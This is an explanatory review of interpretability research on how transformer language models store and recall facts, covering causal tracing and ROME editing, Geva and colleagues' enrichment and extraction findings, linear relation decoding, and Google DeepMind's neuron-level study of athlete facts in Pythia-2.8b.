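# Later studies of how transformers recall facts, and what they changed in Kevin Meng's account

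## What Meng and colleagues claimed in 2022

A language model recalls a fact when it completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Training stores the fact somewhere in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that turn input text into a prediction, rather than in a table where someone could look it up. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into understandable parts, want to know where facts are stored in the weights and how the model retrieves them.

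Much of the work on how transformers recall facts starts from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a 2022 paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues. They argued that GPT-style models recall a fact in a fairly small part of the network, while processing one piece of the prompt. They split a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being in the downtown of some city) and an object (Seattle).

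### The parts of a transformer

GPT models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has seven: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "downtown". The subject's name ends at "le", so "le" is the last subject token and the first position at which the model has the whole name.

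Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers (48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Meng and colleagues mainly studied). Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is just the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. For one position and one layer,

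new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output comes from several attention heads running in parallel. Each head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the residual stream at another, and it can only move information forward. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the architecture hides all later tokens from each position, whatever the input. So nothing the model computes at "le" can depend on the words "is in downtown". This restriction complicates a simple account of recall.

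The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "downtown" into a probability for every possible next token.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on the same prompt to find out which of these intermediate states matter for recalling a fact.

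1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The experimenters save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The noise is large, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. The model can still read "is in downtown" but has lost much of the information about what is in downtown, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
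3. In the third run they add the same noise, but at one chosen token and one chosen layer they put back the state saved from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as usual.

If "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored state carried information needed for the prediction. Repeating this for every token and layer shows which states matter. Meng and colleagues call this method causal tracing. It is a type of what most researchers now call activation patching.

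The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct attribute from the clean run to the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is how much restoring that state alone raises the probability above its level in the corrupted run.

As an invented example, suppose "Seattle" gets 60% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 50 percentage points. Suppose also that restoring the state at "le" after layer 15 raises "Seattle" to 40%, while restoring the state at "is" after the same layer raises it only to 12%. The indirect effects are 30 points and 2 points. The indirect effects of all the states need not add up to the total effect. The state at "le" after layer 16 contains most of what was there after layer 15, so restoring it might well recover the same 30 points.

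### What the traces showed in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. According to the appendix of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the correct attribute had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% under noise. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

The map had two bright regions. One was in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is read from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect, which is a lot for one vector several words before the model has to answer.

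To find which kind of layer was responsible, they then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs instead of the whole state. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had a negligible effect, so these figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, about a fifth of the network. The 6.6 is therefore not strictly comparable with the 8.7 from restoring the whole state at one layer. Recall looks concentrated compared with the whole grid of tokens and layers, but it seems to involve more than one layer.

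A further experiment tried to distinguish states that already contain the answer from states that later MLP layers still have to process. Meng and colleagues again restored a clean state at the last subject token, but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The restored information could still travel up the residual stream, but it could not change the MLP outputs. With the MLP layers severed in this way, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The natural reading is that low-layer states identify the subject, the middle MLP layers use them to produce information about the subject, and high-layer states already include that information. When Meng and colleagues severed attention in the same way, they saw no such transition between low and high layers.

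In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the test in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Severing attention at the last subject token again barely changed the curve. However, attention in GPT-J's earliest layers had a strong effect. They attributed this to the model combining the several tokens of a name into one representation, so even their own account gives attention an early role at the subject.

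The averages also obscure exceptions. In some of the appendix's traces, the last subject token is not decisive. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important token belongs to "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of Windows Media Player it is "Windows". This seems reasonable, since the first word gives the answer away, but it means that the last subject token is typically, not always, the decisive one.

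The noise is a more serious worry. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reran the MLP test on GPT-2 XL, swapping the subject instead of adding noise, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping, and the clear bump around layer 16 was hard to see with swapped names. Zhang and Nanda suspect that heavy noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, which could distort the result, but they don't go so far as to call the noise-based findings illusory. Meng and colleagues had found a similar pattern with other corruptions, but those were all forms of noise.

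The general layout has held up better than the exact height of the peak. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two regions in four newer models, including some that do not generate text from left to right, and a separate gradient-based method identified the same early region. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) also reports both regions in every language model tested, but there attention layers as well as MLP layers are active in the early region.

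### The localized hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used the traces to propose a mechanism in which each MLP layer in the middle of the network takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs a vector that encodes memorized properties of that subject. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream at the last subject token. Attention in the higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

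Earlier work on BERT, an older transformer, had found that exchanging neighbouring layers changes the model's behaviour very little. Meng and colleagues inferred that the order of the middle layers has no special role either, and conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. The traces alone could not establish this, because they only show which states a prediction depends on. To find out what a layer could store, Meng and colleagues had to rewrite one, which they did next.

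### Writing a fact into one layer

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that enters W at the last subject token, and it stands for the subject. The value is the vector that comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key k by averaging that incoming vector over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v which, put in place of the layer's output at that token, makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally it changes W so that W maps k exactly to v and otherwise disturbs the stored associations as little as possible. The solution has a closed form:

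new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C summarises the keys that the layer receives on ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required. For a different key, the size of the output shift depends on that key's overlap with k, adjusted by C. The method is called "rank-one" because the added term, a column vector times a row vector, is a matrix of rank one.

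Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to help distinguish a change in a model's stored knowledge from an edit that merely makes it repeat a sentence. Each record has a subject, a relation, the true attribute and a false one to write in. It also has two rephrasings of the prompt, to test whether the edit carries over to other wordings, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old attribute is true, to test whether the edit leaves them unchanged. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. Researchers still use the dataset. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), for example, takes its facts from CounterFact.

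On 7,500 of these records, ROME made the false attribute more probable than the true one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on rephrasings. For neighbouring subjects, the true attribute remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original prompt, but the true attribute remained more probable in only 40.4% of cases for neighbouring subjects. These scores measure only which of the two attributes is more probable, not whether the model would say the new one.

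Meng and colleagues had two reasons to count ROME's results as evidence about recall, and not just as evidence that it was a good editing tool. First, when they tried ROME at different tokens and layers, edits worked best at the location identified by the traces, the last subject token in the middle layers, and carried over to new wordings best at layer 18. Second, editing attention in the later layers failed because the change didn't hold beyond the original sentence. GPT-2 XL would complete that sentence with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it went back to describing a symbol of France. Their project page presents this as a distinction between knowing a fact and saying it, with the knowledge in the middle MLP layers.

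A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that training put the original fact there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that the location identified by tracing does not predict whether an edit succeeds. Meng and colleagues soon extended ROME into MEMIT, which they describe as writing thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several MLP layers. Meng's 2024 MIT thesis, *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, still describes recall as "a sparse, localizable computation in the MLP weights" of the GPT models studied.

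### What the account left open

The hypothesis's most obvious omission is how the model uses the relation to select an answer. At "le" the model has no access to "is in downtown", so the vector there must be the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the architect or the year of completion. The middle MLP layers therefore cannot single out "Seattle" as the answer. At most they retrieve various facts about the Space Needle, and a later step has to select the city.

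This raises a question about the role the account gives to attention. Copying all the accumulated information to the last token would copy the architect as well as the city. Either the attention heads select which information to move, or later layers pick out the relevant part after it arrives. Causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues used it, does not distinguish between the two. Mor Geva and colleagues later studied this more directly by blocking attention between chosen positions, a method called attention knockout.

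Geva and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that individual neurons in an MLP layer act as keys, each with its own value. Meng and colleagues instead treated the layer's whole second matrix as a single linear memory, which makes the ROME formula possible. But any matrix can serve as such a memory, and the formula gives a way to add an entry without explaining how the trained weights produce the existing ones. It remained unknown how several MLP layers together turn the vector for "Space Needle" into one that contains "Seattle", and whether anyone could follow that computation neuron by neuron.

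## Geva and colleagues on enrichment and extraction

Causal tracing had shown which internal states matter for recall, but not how the relation helps to select the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they sampled CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J). For example, the attribute for "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple".

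### Attention knockout

Only attention heads move information between tokens, so any information about Beats Music at the last token of the prompt must have arrived through them. A head computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights, which set how much information it moves from each one. Attention knockout sets the score between two chosen tokens to minus infinity, so the weight becomes zero and the later token receives nothing from the earlier one in that layer.

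Causal tracing shows where information is. Knockout leaves the prompt intact and cuts a route, so it shows where information travels.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to other tokens, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and repeated this throughout the network. Blocking the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. Blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers. These are relative changes, so a 60% drop takes a probability of 50% to 20%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject. Subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the prompt named the subject before or after the relation.

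They also blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. GPT-2 XL's prediction usually survived if the unblocked token was the last in the name, but typically lost 50 to 100% of its probability if the token was an earlier one. This method adds no noise, and its results support Meng's choice of token.

The sizes of the drops are less certain than their order. Blocking the first token of a prompt hurts these models' predictions whatever that token is, and many prompts start with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 fell from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks still appeared in the same order.

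### How the subject's vector fills with attributes

To see what the subject's vector contains by the time the model uses it, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output step, which normally follows the last layer, to an intermediate vector. This ranks the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top of the ranking at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL includes "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35 it includes "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

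The attributes rate is the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that also appear in a list of words related to the subject. Geva and colleagues built each list from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject by name, then removed common words and short fragments, which left about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. Any uncommon word that occurs near the name counts as an attribute, so the rate measures association more than knowledge of particular facts.

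At the last subject token, the rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the other positions measured. The average of the name's raw token vectors scores only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the model adds most of these associations while it processes the name. Geva and colleagues call this build-up subject enrichment.

They then tested which layers do the enriching by setting the output of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at the last subject token to zero. Zeroing early MLP layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The 88% may overstate how much of the enrichment takes place in those MLP layers, because zeroing ten layers gives later layers vectors unlike any in their training. But the attention layers were zeroed in the same way, with a much smaller effect.

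That contrast doesn't hold for every model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on newer models. The original rate counted only exact string matches, so they also counted near-synonyms. Early MLP layers again contributed most in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more than the MLP layers at the same token.

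### Extraction events

An enriched vector for Beats Music encodes much more about the company than who owns it. To find where "Apple" emerges, Geva and colleagues projected what each attention layer adds to the last token's vector onto the vocabulary. They count an extraction event when the top-ranked token in this projection matches the model's final prediction.

In GPT-2 XL, attention layers produced at least one extraction event in 68.2% of queries, and MLP layers did in 31.3%. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. These events happen in the upper layers, where subject information had arrived in the knockout experiments. Blocking either the subject or the relation tokens cut the rate for attention layers in GPT-2 XL by more than half. The rate rose back to 44.4% when the last token could attend only to itself and the last subject token.

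Extraction can't generally be explained as attention copying an attribute that already ranks first in the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues checked the attribute's rank there at each extraction event and found an average of 999.5, whereas in the attention output it ranks first by definition. A few very poor rankings can inflate an average like this, so it doesn't show that attention improves the rank this much every time.

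Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's vectors, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Using early versions of the other tokens' vectors reduced it less.

Finally, they examined the weights of the attention heads. Each head has a matrix that determines its output for a given input vector, and combining this matrix with the model's token vectors shows which output tokens each input token promotes. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the attribute among its ten strongest outputs for a token of the subject. For example, one head in GPT-2 XL pairs "iPod" with "Apple". Geva and colleagues concluded that attention weights encode facts too, although a head with such weights might only extract a fact that earlier layers supplied.

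### What this does to Meng's hypothesis

The outline of Meng's hypothesis still holds. The model assembles information about the subject at the last subject token, MLP layers do most of the assembling in these two models, and attention carries the result to the end of the prompt.

However, Geva and colleagues find that the lookup is earlier and more spread out. Meng and colleagues had placed it in the middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues find that the early ones matter most for enrichment. This difference is partly due to measurement, since tracing follows a single answer and the attributes rate counts every related word. Attention's role changes more. In Meng's account, attention copies accumulated information, but Geva and colleagues find that its output usually ranks the requested attribute first, so much of the selection has happened by the time the information arrives.

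In Geva and colleagues' account, information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does, so the vector there can influence what the attention heads take from the subject. Meng's hypothesis did not include this step.

Both tools behind these results have limits. Reading a vector through the vocabulary is an approximation that is worse in early layers, so some of the rise in the attributes rate could come from the approximation improving. Geva and colleagues answer that the rate also increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is good. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how much of the earlier rise is real. Knockout can miss information that passes between two tokens before the blocked layers begin. Blocking a range of layers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

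The sample also includes only correct answers, so the results cannot show whether a wrong answer comes from poor enrichment or failed extraction. Even among the correct answers, nearly a third in GPT-2 XL had no extraction event in any attention layer.

### Extraction as a linear map

Meng was a co-author of a study that asked how complicated the step from subject to attribute really is. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything the model does between the two with one formula per relation:

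output vector ≈ βWs + b.

The vector s is taken at the last subject token in an intermediate layer, and the output vector is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the attribute. The matrix W gives how much each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector b is a constant for the relation. W alone underestimates the changes, so Hernandez and colleagues scale it up by β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J.

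They tested 47 relations and measured how often the formula predicts the same first token as the full model for new subjects. For 48% of the relations, it agreed with GPT-J on more than 60% of subjects. But many of these relations are hardly facts about the world, such as the comparative form of an adjective (98%). Only seven of the 26 factual relations exceeded 60%. These include a country's capital (88%), an athlete's sport (76%) and a person's university (64%), though the university figure is inflated because many of the answers share the first token "University".

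The formula fails almost completely for a company's chief executive (6%) and a person's father (7%), even though GPT-J names the chief executives of 69 companies correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the range of possible names is too large for a linear code at one layer, and that the model uses a more complicated procedure instead, perhaps over several layers.

Where the formula works, it seems to capture something the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues inverted it to calculate the change to the vector for Miles Davis that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". With that change, GPT-J predicted "guitar" as Davis's instrument. Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across relations.

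The formula can also find a correct attribute when the model gives a wrong answer, which extends slightly beyond Geva's sample. GPT-J almost always repeats "Oslo" after a prompt has twice stated that Oslo is the capital of England, but the formula can still recover "London" from the vector for "England". On 11,891 such prompts, the formula ranked the true attribute first 54% of the time, compared with 2% for the model's own output.

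Later work has questioned whether linearity is a property of the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for fathers. They could largely predict it from what each subject's vector makes the model ready to produce after the neutral phrase "is known for" (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations). For fathers, the formula agrees with the model 38 percentage points less often than predicted, which they attribute to the difficulty of picking one name out of hundreds. The attributes rate did not predict the spread in any of the seven models they tested. In OLMo the correlation was −0.40, so a vector can be full of related words without making a particular attribute easy to read.

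*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a formula fitted to one relation often works for others that share a broad property, such as gender or country. This suggests that the formulas capture broad properties of the subject more than specific relations.

### Several contributions that add up

The formula handles some relations badly, including the country a landmark is in, at 36%. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) use this same relation in *Summing Up The Facts* to argue that the model has no single extraction step. Their prompt is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and their main model is Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

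The residual stream is a sum, and the step from its final vector to the token scores is nearly linear, so they can calculate how much each attention head or MLP layer adds directly to the score of "Italy", "Rome" or any other token. For each head, they also split that amount by the earlier token the head read it from. They distinguish four kinds of contribution across 106 prompts they wrote by hand.

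Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. When the subject is the Colosseum, one such head raises "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". These heads mostly respond to the subject regardless of the relation, so they also supply attributes that don't fit the relation. A head that specialises in sports still raises "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Another sports head produces "fight" when applied to the vector for the Colosseum.

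Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the building. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. One in layer 23 adds 0.96 points to "Italy" from the Colosseum's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's. The MLP layers at the last token behave much like relation heads, raising the scores of many countries without favouring the right one.

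These effects are visible in the final ranking, which puts "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania is a country but has nothing to do with the Colosseum, while Rome is the right place but not a country. "Italy" ranks first because it is a country and is also connected to the Colosseum.

Across the whole dataset, subject heads contribute 18% of the correct attribute's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that lower the score. Removing any one group's direct contribution made predictions clearly worse. For the country prompts, it raised the model's loss, a measure of its error, by 207% to 710%.

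This changes the last step of Geva and colleagues' account, in which the relation steers what the heads take from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject varied with the relation in a way they could interpret, and all of them dealt with countries. In most of their examples, the model selected the right answer by adding two lists that overlap on it. The two sets of results are compatible. Geva and colleagues identify extraction events from the output of a whole attention layer, which is a sum over many heads, so "Apple" could rank first in that sum even if no single head selected it.

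An experiment by Popovič and Färber (2026) gives some support to both accounts. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property directly from internal vectors, to tell five relations apart just before the model names the answer. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the probes were right 91% of the time when they used everything the attention heads had gathered, and 65% of the time when they used only what the heads had taken from the last subject token. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. So what the heads take from the subject differs by relation, but much of the signal comes from other tokens. Some of that 65% may reflect the type of subject, since people and cities tend to appear in different relations.

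Chughtai and colleagues also found that part of the subject's information moves to the relation's tokens before it reaches the end of the prompt. When they stopped the earlier relation tokens from attending to the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth place in what the layer-23 head took from the relation. Geva's knockout experiments cut only the routes into the last token, so they don't prevent this earlier movement. Some of the drop that Geva and colleagues attribute to losing the relation could therefore come from losing subject information that had already moved there.

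Chughtai and colleagues call the boundaries between the types of head somewhat arbitrary, and their prompts cover mostly tidy categories such as sports, cities and countries. Subject information also seems to leak into the relation's tokens more in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. It stopped when the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the subject.

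## Google DeepMind's attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

Geva and colleagues had found that early MLP layers add attributes to the vector at the last subject token, but not how the neurons in those layers do it. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out for one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, in *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from Google DeepMind.

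The Google DeepMind researchers studied Pythia-2.8b, which Chughtai and colleagues also used. Each prompt gave a solved example about Tiger Woods and golf, then continued with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From several thousand athletes, they kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This selection guarantees that the model is right about all 1,500, though a few of those answers may be lucky guesses.

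### Why athletes' names

Most name tokens appear in many people's names. Neither "Adam" nor "Smith" alone is enough to identify Adam Smith, because Adam Driver and Will Smith each share one of those tokens. So the model usually can't attach a sport to a single token. It has to detect that the first name is "Michael" and the surname is "Jordan", which is a logical AND, before supplying "basketball".

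Nanda and colleagues also expected to find superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Superposition causes interference between features that are active at the same time, but facts about different people rarely interfere, because "Michael Jordan" and "Babe Ruth" never end at the same token. There are also always more facts to learn, so training should favour compression. However, the layers they ended up studying have about 50,000 neurons in total, far more than 1,500 athletes require, so the case for superposition depends on what else those neurons have to store.

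### A circuit in three steps

By removing parts of the model and checking whether the sport survived, Google DeepMind's researchers reduced recall to three steps.

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the tokens of the name together at the last subject token. For a two-token name, the result is close to a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. "Duncan" has different vectors in the two roles.
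2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport.
3. An attention head called L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16, counting from zero) reads the sport from that vector and raises the score of the matching word at the end of the prompt.

They tested the third step with a probe that needed no training on athletes. They made a three-way classifier by multiplying the head's weights by the model's output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". It was right for 98% of athletes when applied to the last subject token just before layer 16. It was already right for about 90% after layer 6, and deleting everything in the prompt before the name reduced accuracy only slightly.

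The lookup still worked after heavy pruning. When the researchers replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, the probe still scored 85% after layer 6, or 94% if they kept the MLP layers up to layer 15. They think these later layers mostly strengthen the representation of a sport that the earlier ones have found. For two-token names, they passed the sum of the two name vectors through only MLP layers 2 to 6. This five-layer network recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. It leaves out some of what the full model does, but it is small enough to study closely.

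L16H20 seems to convert an attribute that is already present, since its weights can recover the sport ten layers before the head runs. Geva and colleagues had concluded that some heads store facts themselves, such as the pairing of "iPod" with "Apple". Both findings could be right. "iPod" is distinctive enough for a head to map it straight to a company, while a head that reads a sum of name tokens has no good way to single out Michael Jordan. Because Google DeepMind used people's names, it studied facts that heads are especially unlikely to store.

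### Why adding the names is not enough

Suppose one neuron is supposed to detect basketball players. It gives each name token a weight, adds the two weights and fires if the total exceeds 1. It should fire for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but not for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. With some invented weights, the totals are:

| | Jordan (1.1) | Duncan (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Michael (0.1) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
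| Tim (0.9) | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The neuron fires for both players and not for Michael Duncan, but it fires more strongly for Tim Jordan than for either player. No weights can make it fire for only the two players. The two real names use the same four tokens as the two false ones, so the totals for each pair add up to the same number, here 2.5. If both real names have totals above 1, that sum is above 2, so at least one false name must also have a total above 1.

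A neuron can avoid the problem by detecting only one athlete. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each contribute 1 and the neuron subtracts 1, its output is positive only when both are present. This scheme is easy to understand but wasteful, because it needs a separate neuron for each athlete. The researchers proposed two schemes that need fewer neurons, and stated both in a strong form so that experiments could refute them.

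### Single-step detokenization

In the first scheme, many neurons each compute an AND on the raw name tokens and directly output everything the model has stored about the person. Each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons, so the right attributes add up while the wrong ones mostly cancel. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this scheme.

If every neuron works from the raw tokens, the MLP layers should not depend on one another. To test this, the researchers replaced what one MLP layer passes to a later one with its average, but left intact what it passes to the heads that read out the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths from layer 2. This alone isn't conclusive, because layer 2 might always change the tokens in the same way, for example by doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might merely rely on that change.

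The scheme also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete, including his sport, league, college, shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. They ablated each neuron in layers 2 to 6 separately and compared its effects on different facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between Jordan's draft year (1984) and an Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both are years. Ablating one neuron at a time can mislead if others compensate, but under the scheme these neurons work independently, so the test is fair.

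The last prediction concerned where the AND happens. The researchers defined a neuron's non-linear excess as

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other Jordans) − E(other Michaels) + E(everyone else),

where E is the neuron's average activation on those names. If a neuron averages 5, 2, 2 and 1 on the four groups, its excess is 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2. A neuron that just adds the two names has an excess of zero, an AND has a positive one and an OR has a negative one.

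A neuron's excess can arise in its own activation function (the GELU, a smooth function that suppresses negative inputs) or already be present in its input. Single-step detokenization predicts that it arises in the GELU. But among neurons that directly affect L16H20's output, the neuron's own GELU contributed a median of only about 23% of the excess, so most of the combining had happened in earlier layers. The experiment involved many subjective choices, and some of these neurons may only amplify information about the sport that earlier neurons produced. Still, the result agrees with the other two tests, and together the three make the strong form of the scheme very hard to defend.

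### Hash and lookup

In the second scheme, the first few MLP layers turn each name into a hash, a vector that is nearly unrelated to the vector for any other name, even one that shares a token. Later layers look up the hash. This solves the Duncan problem, because a basketball neuron can add up the hashes of all basketball players without responding to Michael Duncan. Hashing doesn't depend on facts about athletes, and even an MLP layer with random weights should do it fairly well.

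Two results suggest that the early layers do more than hash names. The researchers trained probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest. With pure hashing, accuracy should stay at chance through the early layers and then jump, but it rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing should also treat known and unknown names alike, but MLP outputs were larger for known names as early as layer 1, which the lookup doesn't need.

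Nanda and colleagues also found some evidence for hashing. If a layer only added the two names, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would sum to the same vector as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLP layers were 60 to 70% of the way to breaking this equality completely. In the residual stream, the figure rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. Any non-linear layer breaks the equality to some degree, but these layers did so significantly more than randomly initialised ones. Training therefore seems to encourage this effect, though it may be a side effect of something else.

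A partial version of the hypothesis survives, in which early layers mostly separate names but also encode some information about the sport. The researchers think their evidence broadly supports this version, but they admit that it is extremely hard to falsify, since a smooth rise, a sudden jump or anything in between would fit.

### One neuron that does make sense

The lookup is partly interpretable. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) responds more to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing the neuron's output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

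The neuron partly amplifies baseball information that is already there, because the directions it reads and writes are similar (a cosine similarity of 0.456, where 1 would mean identical). When the researchers removed the direction it writes and two other baseball directions from its input weights, the 89% fell only to 83%, so it probably does some lookup as well. Another test seemed to show that the neuron uses information unique to each athlete, but the researchers later decided that the method might not have removed what baseball players have in common.

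On Wikipedia text, even this baseball neuron also responds to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". It only partly explains the lookup for one of the three sports, in one of the five layers.

### Is there anything to find?

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that the explanation they were looking for may not exist. They distinguish microfeatures, which describe one example (being Michael Jordan), from macrofeatures, which many examples share (having the first name George). In a pure memorisation task, knowing some answers doesn't help with new cases beyond showing which answers are common. No macrofeature available in the input can be relevant to such a task, because the network could use a relevant one to generalise.

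The intermediate steps of a pure lookup therefore contain either irrelevant macrofeatures or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for every other athlete. Listing those numbers describes the neuron exactly, but the list needn't mean anything. The whole network is then a sum of such lists, which training has adjusted until the right sport gets the highest score. This would also explain the smooth rise in probe accuracy, since a partial sum is a noisy version of the final answer.

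The argument seems right about intermediate values, but a network with one neuron per athlete would also solve a pure memorisation task, and anyone could understand it. So compression, more than memorisation, makes the lists hard to read. The argument also doesn't rule out a comprehensible procedure with meaningless intermediate values. Hash and lookup would have been one. The researchers accept this, but say they know of no efficient way to search for such procedures, because each one they refute has many close variants.

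Recalling an athlete's sport is not pure memorisation either. A probe on the surname alone does better than uninformed guessing, and a name's cultural origin may hint at the sport. Facts also overlap. Anyone who plays in the NBA plays basketball, so a network could save space by storing the two facts together. The researchers call this memorisation with rules of thumb and agree that it could involve meaningful intermediate steps. But the Jordan experiment gives little sign of such steps. His sport and his league were among the nine facts, and the neurons that mattered for one were not noticeably the same as those that mattered for the other.

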